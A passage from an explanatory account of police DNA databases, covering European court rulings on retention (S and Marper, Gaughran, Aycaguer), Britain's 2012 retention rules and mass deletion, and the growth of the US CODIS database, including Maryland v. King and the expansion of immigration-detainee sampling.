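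The government argued that these comparisons meant little because Britain was ahead of everyone else. The court answered that a state claiming a pioneering role "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

By September 2005 the database held 181,000 profiles that police would have had to destroy under the pre-2001 rules. Of these, 8,251, or about 4.6%, had been linked to crime-scene stains from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes. The judges called this evidence impressive, but the figures did not show how many of the links led to convictions, or how many depended on keeping the DNA indefinitely.

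The government also described 18 successful investigations. In ten, including Ronald Castree's, the suspect's DNA matched a stain already on file, so a single search after arrest would have been enough. In four, police had kept DNA from unconvicted suspects, and it matched stains from rape victims up to two years later. Those four cases support retention, though they support keeping profiles for a couple of years better than keeping them for life.

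The court accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime, but it ruled against the government because of how the power to keep DNA worked.

### What "blanket and indiscriminate" meant

The judges said they were struck by the "blanket and indiscriminate nature" of the power. Police could indefinitely keep DNA from anyone arrested over a recordable offence, even one as minor as begging, whatever the suspect's age. Acquitted people had few ways to get their material deleted, and nobody independent reviewed whether keeping it was still justified, based on factors such as the seriousness of the offence, any previous arrests and the strength of the suspicion.

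The judges also worried about stigma. Keeping someone's DNA did not amount to calling that person guilty, but police were treating acquitted people like convicted ones. The government replied that retention had nothing to do with suspicion and was only meant to enlarge the database. The judges found this hard to reconcile with another rule in the same Act, which required police to destroy samples from volunteers who had not agreed to leave them on file, even though those samples would also have enlarged the database. The judges thought retention could be especially harmful to children like S.

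The court wanted a reviewer to consider the strength of suspicion, among other factors, but Woolf had refused to let police sort unconvicted people in that way. The Human Genetics Commission raised the same problem a year later, when it compared people acquitted of murder with people acquitted of taxi touting.

The court awarded S and Marper their costs but no damages, and left the government to choose a remedy. Parliament eventually passed the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Both applicants' samples had been destroyed by the time the Council of Europe published *DNA records of innocent people destroyed after privacy complaint*.

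### What the judges left open

The judges had expressly limited the ruling to people who had been suspected but not convicted of a crime, so it did not settle how long a state could keep DNA from convicted people. They also set no maximum period for unconvicted suspects, although they spoke well of Scotland's limits.

The ruling also left some doubt about a universal database. Sedley had called for one in 2007, partly because of the racial disparity in the existing database. It would address the worry about stigma by singling nobody out, but it would take even less account of a person's conduct or age. Head of Legal thought the judgment had clearly ruled out Sedley's idea. The barrister Timothy Pitt-Payne, writing in January 2009, saw no public demand for it but thought a few well-publicised failures to catch criminals could revive the question.

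### Convicted people in France and Northern Ireland

Jean-Michel Aycaguer hit French gendarmes with an umbrella during a farmers' union demonstration in 2008. He received a two-month suspended sentence and was later fined for refusing to provide DNA for the national database. In *Aycaguer v. France* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 and awarded him €3,000. French law let the state keep DNA profiles for up to 40 years, which in practice meant indefinitely, and it made no allowance for how serious the offence was. The Council of Europe's *Aycaguer v. France* observed that this put him in much the same position as a terrorist. Convicted people also had no way to ask for deletion.

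The same court had earlier rejected a complaint from Germany, *Peruzzo and Martens*, as plainly unfounded. The applicants had repeatedly committed serious offences. German law set no final date for deleting profiles, but it applied only to serious or repeat offenders and required police to review at least every ten years whether they still needed the data. The German rule therefore complied with the Convention even though it could let police keep a profile for longer than the French rule did.

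Fergus Gaughran's case tested the British approach to convicted people. Police in Northern Ireland stopped him at a checkpoint in October 2008 and found he had been driving with almost twice the legal limit of alcohol in his breath. He pleaded guilty, paid a £50 fine and lost his licence for a year. Police destroyed his DNA sample in 2015 but intended to keep his profile, fingerprints and photograph forever. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) records that he lost in the Belfast High Court and then, in 2015, in the UK Supreme Court.

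The Supreme Court's majority thought it was reasonable for the rule to cover all recordable offences, and that keeping a profile indefinitely hardly differed from keeping it until death. Lord Kerr disagreed. The government could not point to evidence that it had considered whether it needed to keep everything from every such offender forever, and he thought a more selective rule was obviously possible.

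The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It reasoned that a DNA profile can expose family relationships after the person has died, so keeping it indefinitely continues to affect living relatives. The court surveyed 31 countries and found only four, apart from the UK, that kept profiles indefinitely after a minor conviction. It said the length of retention was "not necessarily conclusive", but a state that chose to keep data indefinitely needed effective safeguards. Northern Ireland kept Gaughran's data without considering how serious his offence was or whether the data was still needed, and he had almost no chance of a real review.

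The government had argued that the more data police kept, the more crime they prevented. The judges replied that this logic would justify storing information on the whole population and its dead relatives, which would "most definitely be excessive". The case was not about a universal database, so the remark does not settle whether one would be lawful, but it would be a serious concern for a government planning one.

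The court could see from Gaughran's photograph how waiting for new uses to appear worked in practice. The Supreme Court had relied on the photograph being held on a separate local database that could not match faces. By the time Strasbourg ruled, police could upload it to a national database with facial recognition software. The domestic courts' finding about what police could do with the photograph was out of date, which the Strasbourg judges gave as one reason for not deferring to them.

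### The EU's rules for police

EU countries must also comply with a 2016 directive that allows police to process genetic and biometric data only when "strictly necessary". In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-205/21 that Bulgarian authorities could not systematically collect fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone formally accused of an intentional offence prosecuted by the state. They first had to show that they strictly needed the person's data for a specific purpose and that nothing less intrusive would do.

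A year later, in C-118/22, the court considered the case of a Bulgarian man convicted of giving false evidence. He had served his sentence, but police could keep his data until he died. The court held that a state may not apply such a rule to everyone convicted of an intentional offence unless it regularly reviews whether police still need the data and gives people the right to have unneeded data erased.

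The third ruling, C-57/23 in November 2025, gave police more freedom. Czech law could allow them to collect data from anyone accused or suspected of an intentional offence, provided they met the directive's requirements, including strict necessity. The law could also let police set retention periods through internal rules, with no statutory maximum, as long as it required regular reviews. The court accepted that clear and accessible decisions by national courts could supply some of the detail missing from legislation, so the requirement for statutory authorization is weaker than it might sound.

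Neither European court has set a limit on the size of a DNA database. They ask police to distinguish between cases and reconsider old decisions, so how much the rulings restrain a database depends heavily on how seriously police carry out these reviews.

### Whether courts act too late

The dates of these cases support a common objection to relying on judges, that they step in only after years of growth. S and Marper won more than seven years after their arrests, and the British database kept growing in the meantime. Gaughran waited more than eleven years. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the French database held over three million people by 2015, two years before Aycaguer won.

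Winning in court did not lead to quick changes either. France's Constitutional Council had criticised the French rules in September 2010. Convicted people gained a right to seek early deletion in 2019, and a decree of October 2021 finally tied retention periods to the seriousness of the offence, according to the Council of Europe's *France reinforces the guarantees around the FNAEG (National Computerised DNA Database)*.

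But the early challenges in Britain failed because of the judges' reasoning, not because the courts were slow. The High Court ruled ten months after the 2001 Act took effect, when it would have been fairly easy to stop the expansion. The judges approved it, partly out of deference to Parliament and partly because they considered only how police were using samples at the time.

Some of the delay was also useful, because the Strasbourg court could rely on several years of British results and on the laws of countries that had chosen stricter limits. Those results did not exist in 2001, so a court asked to strike down the Act that summer would have had to guess at both the benefits and the harm. When a country adopts a technology first, judges may have few foreign laws to compare with its own, which is presumably why the Strasbourg court said that a pioneer has a special responsibility. A late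 ruling can still get DNA profiles deleted, but it cannot undo the arrests and searches police have already made with them.

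## 2009 to today: the British retention law and the mass deletion

The British government took almost five years to carry out the Strasbourg court's December 2008 ruling in *S and Marper*. The new rules took effect in England and Wales on 31 October 2013. Police kept adding profiles in the meantime, and by March 2012 the database held 7,178,359 profiles from individuals.

### The 2009 proposals and the 2010 Act

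The Labour government opened a consultation in May 2009. It proposed a retention period of six years, or twelve in some cases, for the profiles of people who had been arrested but not convicted. Skinner and Wienroth read this as an attempt to concede as little as possible. Shami Chakrabarti, then director of Liberty, said it was not quite "a complete two fingers to the court of human rights" but came close.

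However, the government went further on DNA samples than the court had required. It proposed to destroy every sample, including those from convicted people, once a laboratory had made a profile from it. Liberty had suggested much the same thing to the Court of Appeal in 2002, without success.

Ministers at first wanted to set the retention periods themselves through regulations. Two parliamentary committees objected that the subject was too important for that, and the Labour MP Diane Abbott complained that the database had "emerged sideways and incrementally" without proper scrutiny. The government gave way and put its rules into the Crime and Security Act, which became law on 8 April 2010. The Act would have allowed police to keep an unconvicted adult's profile for six years.

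Labour lost power in May, and the retention rules never took effect. The UK government's *Progress on implementing the S and Marper Judgement* (2013), a paper for the Council of Europe, explains that the new coalition thought the Act did too little for privacy. Its replacement, the Protection of Freedoms Act, became law on 1 May 2012. The coalition's motives were mixed. The Liberal Democrats and some Conservatives had campaigned against what they called the "database state", and the whole government wanted to spend less on policing and forensic science.

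Labour's Yvette Cooper said the coalition was "going too far" and ignoring evidence that retained DNA helped to catch serious criminals and clear innocent people. The four rape investigations that the government had described in Strasbourg gave her some support. Under the 2012 Act, police in such a case would still have the suspect's profile if they had charged him with a serious offence shortly before, but normally not if they had arrested him for something minor.

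The Strasbourg judges had set no maximum period, so they might not have rejected a six-year rule. The stricter limits owe at least as much to the election as to the court's ruling. The requirement for statutory authorization also helped, though by accident. If ministers could have used regulations in 2009, the six-year rule might well have taken effect before they left office.

### What the 2012 Act allows police to keep

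Ministers modelled the Act on Scottish law, which the Strasbourg judges had praised. Both let police keep some unconvicted people's profiles for three years, but the Act is stricter because a court can extend that period only once. It is also stricter on samples, which Scottish police could keep for as long as the profile.

The Act separates "qualifying" offences (mainly violence, sexual offences, terrorism, robbery and burglary) from all other recordable offences, which officials call minor. The table follows the summary that the National DNA Database Strategy Board (2013) gave Parliament. The same retention periods apply to fingerprints, but the Act does not cover the photographs police take of people in custody.

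| Person or material | Qualifying offence | Minor offence |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, convicted or cautioned | Profile kept indefinitely | Profile kept indefinitely |
| Under 18, convicted or cautioned | Indefinitely | First time: five years plus any time in custody, or indefinitely if the sentence is five years or more. Second time: indefinitely |
| Charged, not convicted | Three years, plus two if a court agrees | Deleted after one speculative search |
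| Arrested, not charged | Deleted after one speculative search, unless the Biometrics Commissioner allows three years (a court may add two) | Deleted after one speculative search |
| Given a penalty notice for disorder (an on-the-spot fine) | Does not apply | Two years |
| DNA sample, from anyone | Destroyed once a profile exists, and within six months at most | The same |

To see how this works, suppose that police in Leeds arrest three people on 1 March 2024, none of whom has a record.

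Police suspect Dana, who is 34, of shoplifting and release her without charge. The speculative search finds no match, and police must delete her DNA profile.

Owen, who is 40, is charged with burglary, and a jury acquits him in November. Police can keep his DNA profile until March 2027 and may ask a court for two more years. If they had arrested him but never charged him, they would have needed approval from the Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official, to keep it.

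Kit, who is 15, has sprayed graffiti on a bus shelter. A court convicts and fines him, so his profile stays on file until March 2029. If he accepts a caution for another minor offence at 17, police can keep the profile for life. They could do the same to an 18-year-old after a first caution. Laboratories must destroy all three samples by the start of September 2024, unless a court may need them as evidence.

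The difference between Dana and Owen reflects a compromise of the kind the Human Genetics Commission had doubted, in which the seriousness of an unproven allegation decides how long police keep a profile. The Strasbourg court had asked for roughly this, and a prosecutor or police officer has at least reviewed the evidence before someone is charged with burglary. But the Act makes no such distinction among convicted adults, so police keep a profile indefinitely after a caution for graffiti as well as after a conviction for murder.

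### Exceptions, and how they have changed

The rule on samples needed an exception before it took effect. As drafted, it covered all biological material from suspects and volunteers, including blood and urine that police take to test for drugs or alcohol. If a defendant claimed in court that a prescription drug had affected his state of mind, prosecutors would have no sample left to test his claim. Police would also have had to destroy samples from rape victims that related to the victims themselves.

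Parliament therefore let police keep a sample for longer if it might be needed as evidence. They may use it only in proceedings for the offence for which they took it, and they may not derive a profile from it for the national database. This limits the purpose much more tightly than "prevention and detection of crime" does, and it works because the permitted purpose is a single case that will eventually end.

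Under a second exception, police can ask the Commissioner to let them keep the profile of someone like Owen even if they never charge him. They apply under section 63G of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, for example because the alleged victim was a child or vulnerable, or because keeping the profile would help to prevent or detect crime. The person has 28 days to object. *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* (Whitelaw, 2026) counted 1,408 applications from October 2013 to the end of 2024. Commissioners approved 993 and refused 208. Nearly half of the applications concerned alleged sexual crimes, and about a fifth of those in a typical year concern children.

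These numbers are tiny beside the hundreds of thousands of profiles that laboratories load every year, so police have not used this exception to rebuild the old system. Forces use it very unevenly. The Metropolitan Police made 826 of the 1,474 applications up to March 2025, while Greater Manchester Police made three. Refusals have become rare. Commissioners refused 48 of the applications made in 2016 but only 15 of those made from 2022 to 2024 combined. Police may have learned to submit only strong cases, or scrutiny may have softened, but we cannot tell which from the totals. Only about 6% of the people concerned submit an objection, so the Commissioner usually hears only the police side.

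The broadest exception is the national security determination, which lets a chief police officer keep the DNA or fingerprints of someone assessed as a risk to national security when the ordinary rules would require deletion. The officer must consider keeping the material necessary and proportionate, and the Commissioner reviews the decision afterwards and can order the material destroyed. A determination can be renewed repeatedly, so in principle police can keep an unconvicted person's DNA for decades.

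Parliament has loosened these rules twice. The 2012 Act limited each determination to two years, and the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 raised the limit to five. Then the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed material to be kept indefinitely for national security purposes if it came from someone with a foreign conviction equivalent to one in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. Police had previously let some of this material expire and kept some for too long.

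There is a reasonable security case for both changes. Between January 2024 and March 2025, police lost material in 26 cases of possible counter-terrorism interest because of missed deadlines, misread legislation and a software fault. They classed three of the losses as high risk. Longer retention periods mean fewer deadlines to miss, but also fewer occasions when anyone must justify keeping the material. Whitelaw noted with approval that chief officers often choose shorter periods than the law permits, frequently one year.

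Chief officers made 651 determinations in those fifteen months, including renewals, and declined to make 35. In 2024/25 the counter-terrorism databases held DNA or fingerprints from 14,505 people, 2,906 of whom had no conviction. The exception is still small, but both changes since 2012 have widened it.

### Deleting 1.8 million profiles

Before the Act could take effect, police and laboratories had to deal with everything they had collected since 1995. Laboratories destroyed 7,753,465 samples between December 2012 and May 2013.

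Most of the samples were in cold storage at three private companies, which destroyed them in batches at weekends. The government's impact assessment put the cost of destroying a sample at three pence and of storing one at ninety pence a year. At that price, keeping 7.75 million samples would have cost nearly £7 million a year. Skinner and Wienroth think it debatable whether the samples were destroyed because of what future scientists might learn from them, because nobody was using them, or because of the cost of storage.

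In December 2011 ministers wrote that scientists could read more from a person's DNA every year, so a government collection of samples became more dangerous as it aged. The London judges who had ruled for the police had preferred to wait until somebody misused the samples. Parliament instead removed the material, which protects against capability drift about as completely as a legislature can.

Destroying the samples made old profiles harder to upgrade. In July 2014, fourteen months after the last of these samples was destroyed, the database moved from 10 loci to 16. Police could no longer upgrade an old profile by retesting the stored sample, and had to swab the person again. That is a modest burden when the person can be found, but it is impossible when the person has disappeared.

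Deleting profiles was harder, because the DNA database does not record convictions, which are held on the Police National Computer. Programmers had to make this computer calculate an expiry date for each of a person's arrests and send a deletion message to the DNA and fingerprint databases when the last date passed. In an example from the Strategy Board, police arrested and released someone in 2010, charged them with a serious offence in 2011, and gave them a penalty notice in 2013. The serious charge would keep the profile until 2014, but the penalty notice extends this to 2015 because its retention period, though shorter, started later.

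The Home Office began with the easiest cases, 504,000 profiles with no matching record on the Police National Computer. Until 2005, police had routinely deleted the computer records of unconvicted people but kept their DNA profiles. The Home Office then deleted 632,000 profiles from people with a single arrest and no further action, followed by 204,000 from people whose single arrest had gone further, for example to an acquittal. Last, it deleted 426,000 profiles from people with several arrests but no ground for retention. The deletions ended in September 2013, with 1,766,000 profiles removed in total.

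Brokenshire (2013), then a Home Office minister, told Parliament in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* that all these profiles came from innocent people, including 480,000 from children. That was not quite accurate, because the total included some children whose five-year retention period had ended after a minor conviction. He also announced that police had added the profiles of 6,800 convicted murderers and sex offenders who had been missing from the database.

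### Why erasing a record is difficult

Police stations held printed copies of fingerprints. Officers had to search filing cabinets by hand to find them, so the government gave forces until the end of January 2014 to destroy them. Digital copies are harder to trace. Skinner and Wienroth report that some insiders doubted whether any record fully disappears from systems that make backups and share data. They conclude that some DNA data that is officially gone still exists, in a state that should make it unusable.

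The routine deletions have not been fully reliable either. The first Biometrics Commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, called full implementation "an impossible task" and found that police had wrongly kept the records of thousands of people and wrongly erased a smaller number. This was partly because the Police National Computer was not always accurate or up to date, and forces needed guidance on when an investigation counts as finished. With police budgets under pressure, officials accepted software that generally produced the right result and told forces to check that a match was lawful before acting on it.

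That check matters because in the 1990s police caught Michael Weir through a profile they should have deleted. A rule that depends on the police to delete things can fail for years without anyone noticing. The newer system is better because expiry dates trigger deletions automatically and someone outside the police can look for mistakes. But MacGregor admitted that he lacked the resources to check compliance systematically. He accepted the ministers' account of the sample destruction partly because laboratories and police forces had no financial reason to keep paying for freezers. That is a sensible inference about samples, which are expensive to store, but it would offer little assurance that digital copies had been deleted, since keeping them costs almost nothing.

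### Whether deletion protected the database

Skinner and Wienroth argue that the deletion helped to secure the database's future. A collection of DNA is useful to police only while courts and the public accept it, and by 2009 that acceptance was in doubt. On this view, giving up the samples and the unconvicted people's profiles protected the rest from further challenge and drew attention away from a larger group, the adults whose profiles police keep indefinitely after any conviction.

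The government's statements fit this account. Lord Taylor, the minister responsible for the database, wrote in 2013 that he hoped the reforms had turned it from a contentious system into one with "wide public support". Ministers also often pointed out that the match rate had kept rising. The deletion attracted very little attention, whereas two years earlier a minister had helped to destroy the hard drives of the abandoned identity card register, which covered only about 15,000 people, in front of the media.

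This does not mean that anyone planned it this way. The Liberal Democrats had wanted limits for their own sake, and a lawful system should be easier to defend than an unlawful one. The settlement also did not protect every practice it left in place. In 2020, the *Gaughran* ruling went against a policy of indefinite retention much like the one the 2012 Act kept for adults in England and Wales. A year earlier, Skinner and Wienroth had written that the debate was closed only for the time being.

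### The people who oversee it

Parliament wrote the database's existing Strategy Board into law in 2012. The board, now called the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, sets the rules for using the database and approves familial searches. Its members have included the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets laboratory standards. But a senior police officer chairs the board, and police forces own the records. Outsiders can argue with the board's decisions mainly because it must report to Parliament every year. The report for the year to March 2025 appeared in December 2025.

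The Ethics Group, founded in 2007, can only advise. In 2012 it recommended that the Home Office collect evidence on how much keeping convicted people's profiles helps solve crimes, separately for qualifying and other offences. The request was well chosen because the Act had just let police keep all those profiles indefinitely. The Home Office promised to gather data on matches under each retention power. The group has since widened its remit and become the Science and Technology Ethics Committee.

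The Biometrics Commissioner is the only one of the three who is both independent and able to order police to destroy material. The Conservative government planned to abolish the post and give its casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of covert surveillance, but the bill ran out of time before the 2024 election. By August 2024 the Commissioner had left, and nobody replaced him for almost eleven months. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes Annual Report for England and Wales* attributed the limited oversight that followed to the government's indecision.

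During the vacancy, police could lawfully keep material under new national security determinations until a Commissioner was available to review them. About 550 determinations were waiting when Francesca Whitelaw, a barrister, took over as interim Commissioner in July 2025. She reviewed 136 in her four months, approving 115, ordering deletion in four cases and challenging the other 17. Even so, the backlog had grown to 677 by the end of October. If a safeguard only reviews decisions after they take effect, leaving the reviewer's post empty removes it without any change in the law.

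William Webster, an academic, became Commissioner in November 2025. His duties include overseeing how police keep, use and destroy DNA, according to the notice *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*. Since January 2026 his office has also monitored the samples that forces keep as possible evidence.

His post may not last in its present form. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, announced a new independent body that would "consolidate and expand the functions of existing oversight roles". Webster welcomed the idea of a single overseer with powers to enforce compliance. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked whether it would have enough money and expertise, a practical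 question given the recent backlog. By then the government had not yet introduced the necessary bill in Parliament.

### What the limits did to size

The number of people on the database fell from about 5.95 million in March 2013 to 4.91 million in March 2014. The full reduction was larger, because the first half-million profiles had already been deleted by March 2013. But by March 2025 the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board estimated that the database covered 6.15 million people, more than before most of the deletions.

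The limits are still working, though. In the year to March 2025, the 157,392 deletions offset almost half of the additions. Some of these deletions fall under separate Scottish or Northern Irish law, but English and Welsh forces supplied about nine in ten of the profiles on file. Only 556 of the deletions were made under the national guidance that lets people request early removal of their records. In the year to March 2009, when the equivalent procedure was almost the only way for an unconvicted person in England or Wales to get off the database, police deleted 283 profiles.

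The law therefore changed who stays on the database more than it changed the database's size. Police now delete the profile of someone like Dana after one search, when they would once have kept it until her hundredth birthday. Convicted adults' profiles stay indefinitely and courts convict more adults every year, so the total can keep growing even if police delete everything the Act requires.

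## 1994 to today: how the United States database grew

Before the American national DNA database opened, Congress passed a statute that established it, listed what it could hold and made unauthorized disclosure a crime. The Human Genetics Commission later wished Britain had done the same. The American database still grew enormously. At first it held mostly the profiles of murderers and sex offenders. By December 2025 it also held the profiles of more than three million people whom the federal government had detained, many of them only over their immigration status.

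The United States DNA database grew in three ways. Legislatures passed statutes that covered more people. Officials began using a power that Congress had granted years earlier but agencies had mostly ignored. Some local agencies also built their own databases, which no legislature had set up.

### How CODIS works

Most American police forces and many crime laboratories belong to cities, counties and states, so the country has many DNA databases. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) connects them through the Combined DNA Index System, or CODIS, which has local, state and national levels. A local laboratory keeps the profiles it makes, mainly from crime scenes. A state laboratory combines these local indexes and adds profiles from offenders across the state. The FBI runs the national index, which has let states search one another's profiles since 1998.

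Suppose a laboratory in Tucson recovers a DNA profile from blood on a broken window. It compares the profile with others from Tucson, and the state laboratory then compares it with those of offenders in Arizona. If nothing matches, a search of the national index may link the profile to someone convicted in Ohio. The index contains no names, so the Arizona laboratory has to contact the one in Ohio to learn who he is.

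Congress authorized the national index in the DNA Identification Act of 1994, part of a large crime bill. The Act let the FBI store profiles from convicted people, crime scenes and unidentified human remains. Laboratories could disclose the profiles to criminal justice agencies for "law enforcement identification purposes", to courts and to defendants. After removing personal details, they could also use the profiles for research and quality control.

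"Identification" can mean confirming who is in a police cell or finding out whose blood is on a window. The Act's wording covers both, and the difference between them became the central issue in the Supreme Court's main case on DNA databases.

Each state decided whom its own police could sample, because the Act did not give anybody the power to take DNA. Congress decided which profiles the national index would accept. A state could therefore collect profiles that the index did not yet accept, but it could use them only within its own borders. In 2003, for example, Virginia began sampling people arrested for violent felonies, before the national index accepted profiles from people who had only been arrested.

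### From sex offenders to people under arrest

In the 1990s most state databases covered only people convicted of sex offences, murder and assault, according to *Spit and Acquit* (2019) by the law professor Andrea Roth. A minority of states added other serious felonies, the class of American crime above misdemeanours. Congress then widened the federal rules every few years.

| Year | Federal statute | What it added |
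|---|---|---|
| 1994 | DNA Identification Act | A national index for convicted people, crime scenes and unidentified remains |
| 2000 | DNA Analysis Backlog Elimination Act | DNA collection from people convicted of listed federal crimes, such as murder and sexual abuse |
| 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorism and other violent federal crimes |
| 2004 | Justice for All Act | All federal felonies; states could also upload profiles of people formally charged |
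| 2005 | DNA Fingerprint Act | People under federal arrest, and foreigners whom the federal government detained; states could also upload profiles of people arrested |

The states also expanded DNA collection, partly because Congress offered them money to collect it from more offenders. About thirty now take DNA from people arrested for some or all felonies. But Roth found that only Wisconsin and New York authorized collection after every misdemeanour conviction, and that a significant minority of states had not extended their laws to people who had merely been arrested. By October 2018, CODIS held over 13 million profiles from offenders and three million from people who had been arrested.

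Accounts differ on when the federal government gained the power to collect DNA from people under arrest. Congress passed the DNA Fingerprint Act as part of a much larger bill on violence against women, which the president signed in January 2006. The Act left the Attorney General to write the regulations, which took effect in January 2009, the year Roth gives.

As in Britain, legislators approved each expansion by amending the law. But Congress had also voted in 1994 to authorize the database, and had listed what it could contain. The list did not prevent growth, because Congress could add a category whenever it had the votes. Unlike Parliament, Congress could not set collection rules for everyone, so states that wanted narrower laws could keep them.

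### *Maryland v. King*

Alonzo King's case reached the Supreme Court because Maryland had one of the newer laws that let police take DNA at arrest. In April 2009 police arrested him for threatening a group of people with a shotgun. Officers swabbed his cheek when they booked him, as state law allowed for people charged with violent crimes or burglary. That August his profile matched DNA from a 2003 rape, in which a masked man with a gun had broken into a woman's home. Nobody had suspected King of the rape. A court convicted him of it and sentenced him to life in prison.

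Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction because it thought the swab was an unconstitutional search. In June 2013 the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Roth quotes Justice Samuel Alito, one of the five, calling the case "perhaps the most important criminal procedure case" in decades.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police who want evidence of a crime normally need some reason to suspect the person they search. The Supreme Court has allowed some searches without suspicion, but usually only when their purpose was something other than ordinary crime control. For example, it let railway companies test workers for drugs after accidents because the aim was safety. In 2000 it rejected police roadblocks in Indianapolis because their main aim was to catch people carrying drugs.

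King's lawyers could therefore argue that the police had searched his DNA for evidence of crimes they had no reason to link to him. Maryland answered that it was identifying the person it had in custody.

Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted Maryland's answer in the majority opinion. He wrote that the swab was, "like fingerprinting and photographing, a legitimate police booking procedure". His argument relied on a broad definition of identity, which included what a person had done as well as the person's name. He reasoned that jail staff need to know whether a new prisoner is dangerous, and that a judge setting bail needs to know whether the defendant has a reason to flee. On this view, learning that King had committed a rape was part of identifying him.

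Justice Antonin Scalia, who usually voted with the court's conservatives, wrote the dissent, and three liberal justices joined him. He said the majority's account of the purpose "taxes the credulity of the credulous". His best evidence was that Maryland law did not allow laboratories to test a sample until the suspect had been to court, and that King's profile did not enter the state database until three months after his arrest. By then, officials had long since identified him and decided whether to release him.

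Scalia also noted that the state compared King's profile with DNA from unsolved crimes, whereas checking his identity would have meant comparing it with the profiles of known people. Police therefore learned whose DNA had been left at the rape scene, but nothing new about who King was. Maryland's statute listed criminal investigation among the purposes of testing, but not identifying people under arrest.

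Kennedy replied that testing was getting faster. The FBI was already trying out machines that could produce a profile in 90 minutes, and a judge could always reconsider bail after learning something new. That is a reasonable argument for testing people once the machines are in use, but it is much weaker as an account of what Maryland did in 2009, and Scalia's argument was stronger on that question.

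The majority also stressed that police had good grounds to arrest King for a serious offence, that a cheek swab is a small intrusion, and that the profile reveals nothing about health. But its description of the swab's purpose decided the case. Because the majority called that purpose identification, it could compare the swab with taking fingerprints. If it had agreed that the swab was for solving other crimes, it would have had to defend searching a man for evidence of a crime that nobody suspected him of.

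The Strasbourg judges in *S and Marper* had addressed the same problem more directly, accepting that Britain kept DNA to solve crimes and asking whether that justified keeping it for everyone sampled. Under the American approach, the government gains far more from how it describes a database, because one built to solve crimes can be treated as a booking procedure if a court accepts that description.

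Scalia predicted that the limit to serious offences would not last. If DNA identifies a man arrested for assault, it identifies one arrested for a traffic offence equally well, so the majority's reasoning has no obvious stopping point. State legislatures have mostly not extended collection that far, which suggests that politics or cost can limit a power when the courts do not.

The majority put off the question of capability drift, much as the British judges had in 2002 and 2004. Kennedy wrote that testing samples for traits such as a predisposition to disease would raise new privacy concerns, which a court could consider if such testing took place. Meanwhile, Maryland kept the samples of convicted people, so they would still be available for such tests.

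He also relied on the protections in Maryland's law, which required the state to destroy the DNA of people it did not convict. Roth counted 29 states that sampled people on arrest, of which only 11 erased the profile automatically after a dismissal or acquittal. In the others, the person had to request erasure.

California has taken DNA from everyone arrested for a suspected felony since 2009. People who are not convicted have a right to have their DNA destroyed, but the state does not tell them so, and they have to work through complicated legal forms. About 2,000 people managed it in 15 years, although hundreds of thousands were eligible, according to *Court Requires California to Clear Its Massive DNA Database*, by the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. The group sued the state, and in February 2025 Judge Victor Hwang ruled in its favour and required the state to produce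 a plan for destroying the DNA automatically (Frey, 2025, *Court Requires State of California to Clear Massive DNA Database*).

### A power over detainees, mostly unused until 2020

A second part of the DNA Fingerprint Act, which attracted less litigation at first, allowed federal agencies to take DNA from anyone "detained under the authority of the United States" who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. It did not require an arrest for a crime, so it covered people held under immigration law, which is mostly civil.

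The 2009 regulations required agencies to use this power but included an exemption. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, did not have to sample detainees when it lacked the staff or resources, and it sampled almost none of them. By August 2016 the national index for detainees contained 23,212 profiles, according to Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024), a critical investigation updated in 2026. The index was growing by one or two thousand profiles a year.

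In October 2019, the Department of Justice proposed removing the exemption, and it did so in a rule that took effect on 8 April 2020. The rule gave the Attorney General, in place of DHS, the final say over which detainees agencies should sample.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had collected nearly a million samples by September 2022, but Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* reports that collection was inconsistent at first. In the 2022 fiscal year, CBP took DNA from about 634,000 of the nearly 1.7 million people it encountered. Some of the others were exempt, but agents also ran out of swab kits, and the records were too poor for Government Accountability Office auditors to tell who had been properly left out.

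By December 2025 the detainee index held 3,345,692 profiles, 144 times as many as in 2016. The FBI keeps this index inside its "offender" index, which police search when they have DNA from a crime scene. Detainees made up about 0.2% of the offender index before the rule changed and more than 17% by the end of 2025.

Congress never voted on this increase, but it is hard to call it unauthorized, because the Act plainly covered detainees and the exemption had come from officials. The government could say that it was finally carrying out the law as written. Yet the legislators who voted for the Act in 2005 never had to consider a programme that would add almost a million people a year. Requiring statutory authorization offers little protection against a power that is already in a statute. To limit such a power, Congress would have needed to include an expiry date, a cap on numbers or a requirement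 to seek its approval before any large increase.

### How Georgetown estimated ICE's share

President Donald Trump signed an order on 20 January 2025 telling officials to take "all appropriate action" to carry out the DNA Fingerprint Act for all detained foreigners. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people inside the country, now seems to do much of this work. Georgetown estimated that ICE supplied nearly 920,000 profiles in 2025.

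Nobody outside the government can count these directly. ICE does not publish its total, and the FBI does not say which agency a profile came from. The researchers therefore worked by subtraction:

- profiles added to the detainee index from December 2024 to December 2025: 995,123
- known submissions from CBP in 2025: about 75,000
- remainder, attributed to ICE: about 920,000

That would be more than 2,500 people a day. ICE's internal records show it took only 3,609 samples in all of fiscal year 2020.

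This estimate of ICE's share may be too high, because 995,123 counts profiles that the FBI finished processing, while 75,000 counts samples that CBP sent in. The FBI reported a backlog of 1.8 million samples at the end of September 2024, so some of the profiles added in 2025 may well have come from people whom CBP had swabbed a year or two earlier. If the laboratory cleared 450,000 such samples during the year, a quarter of the backlog, ICE's share would fall to about 470,000.

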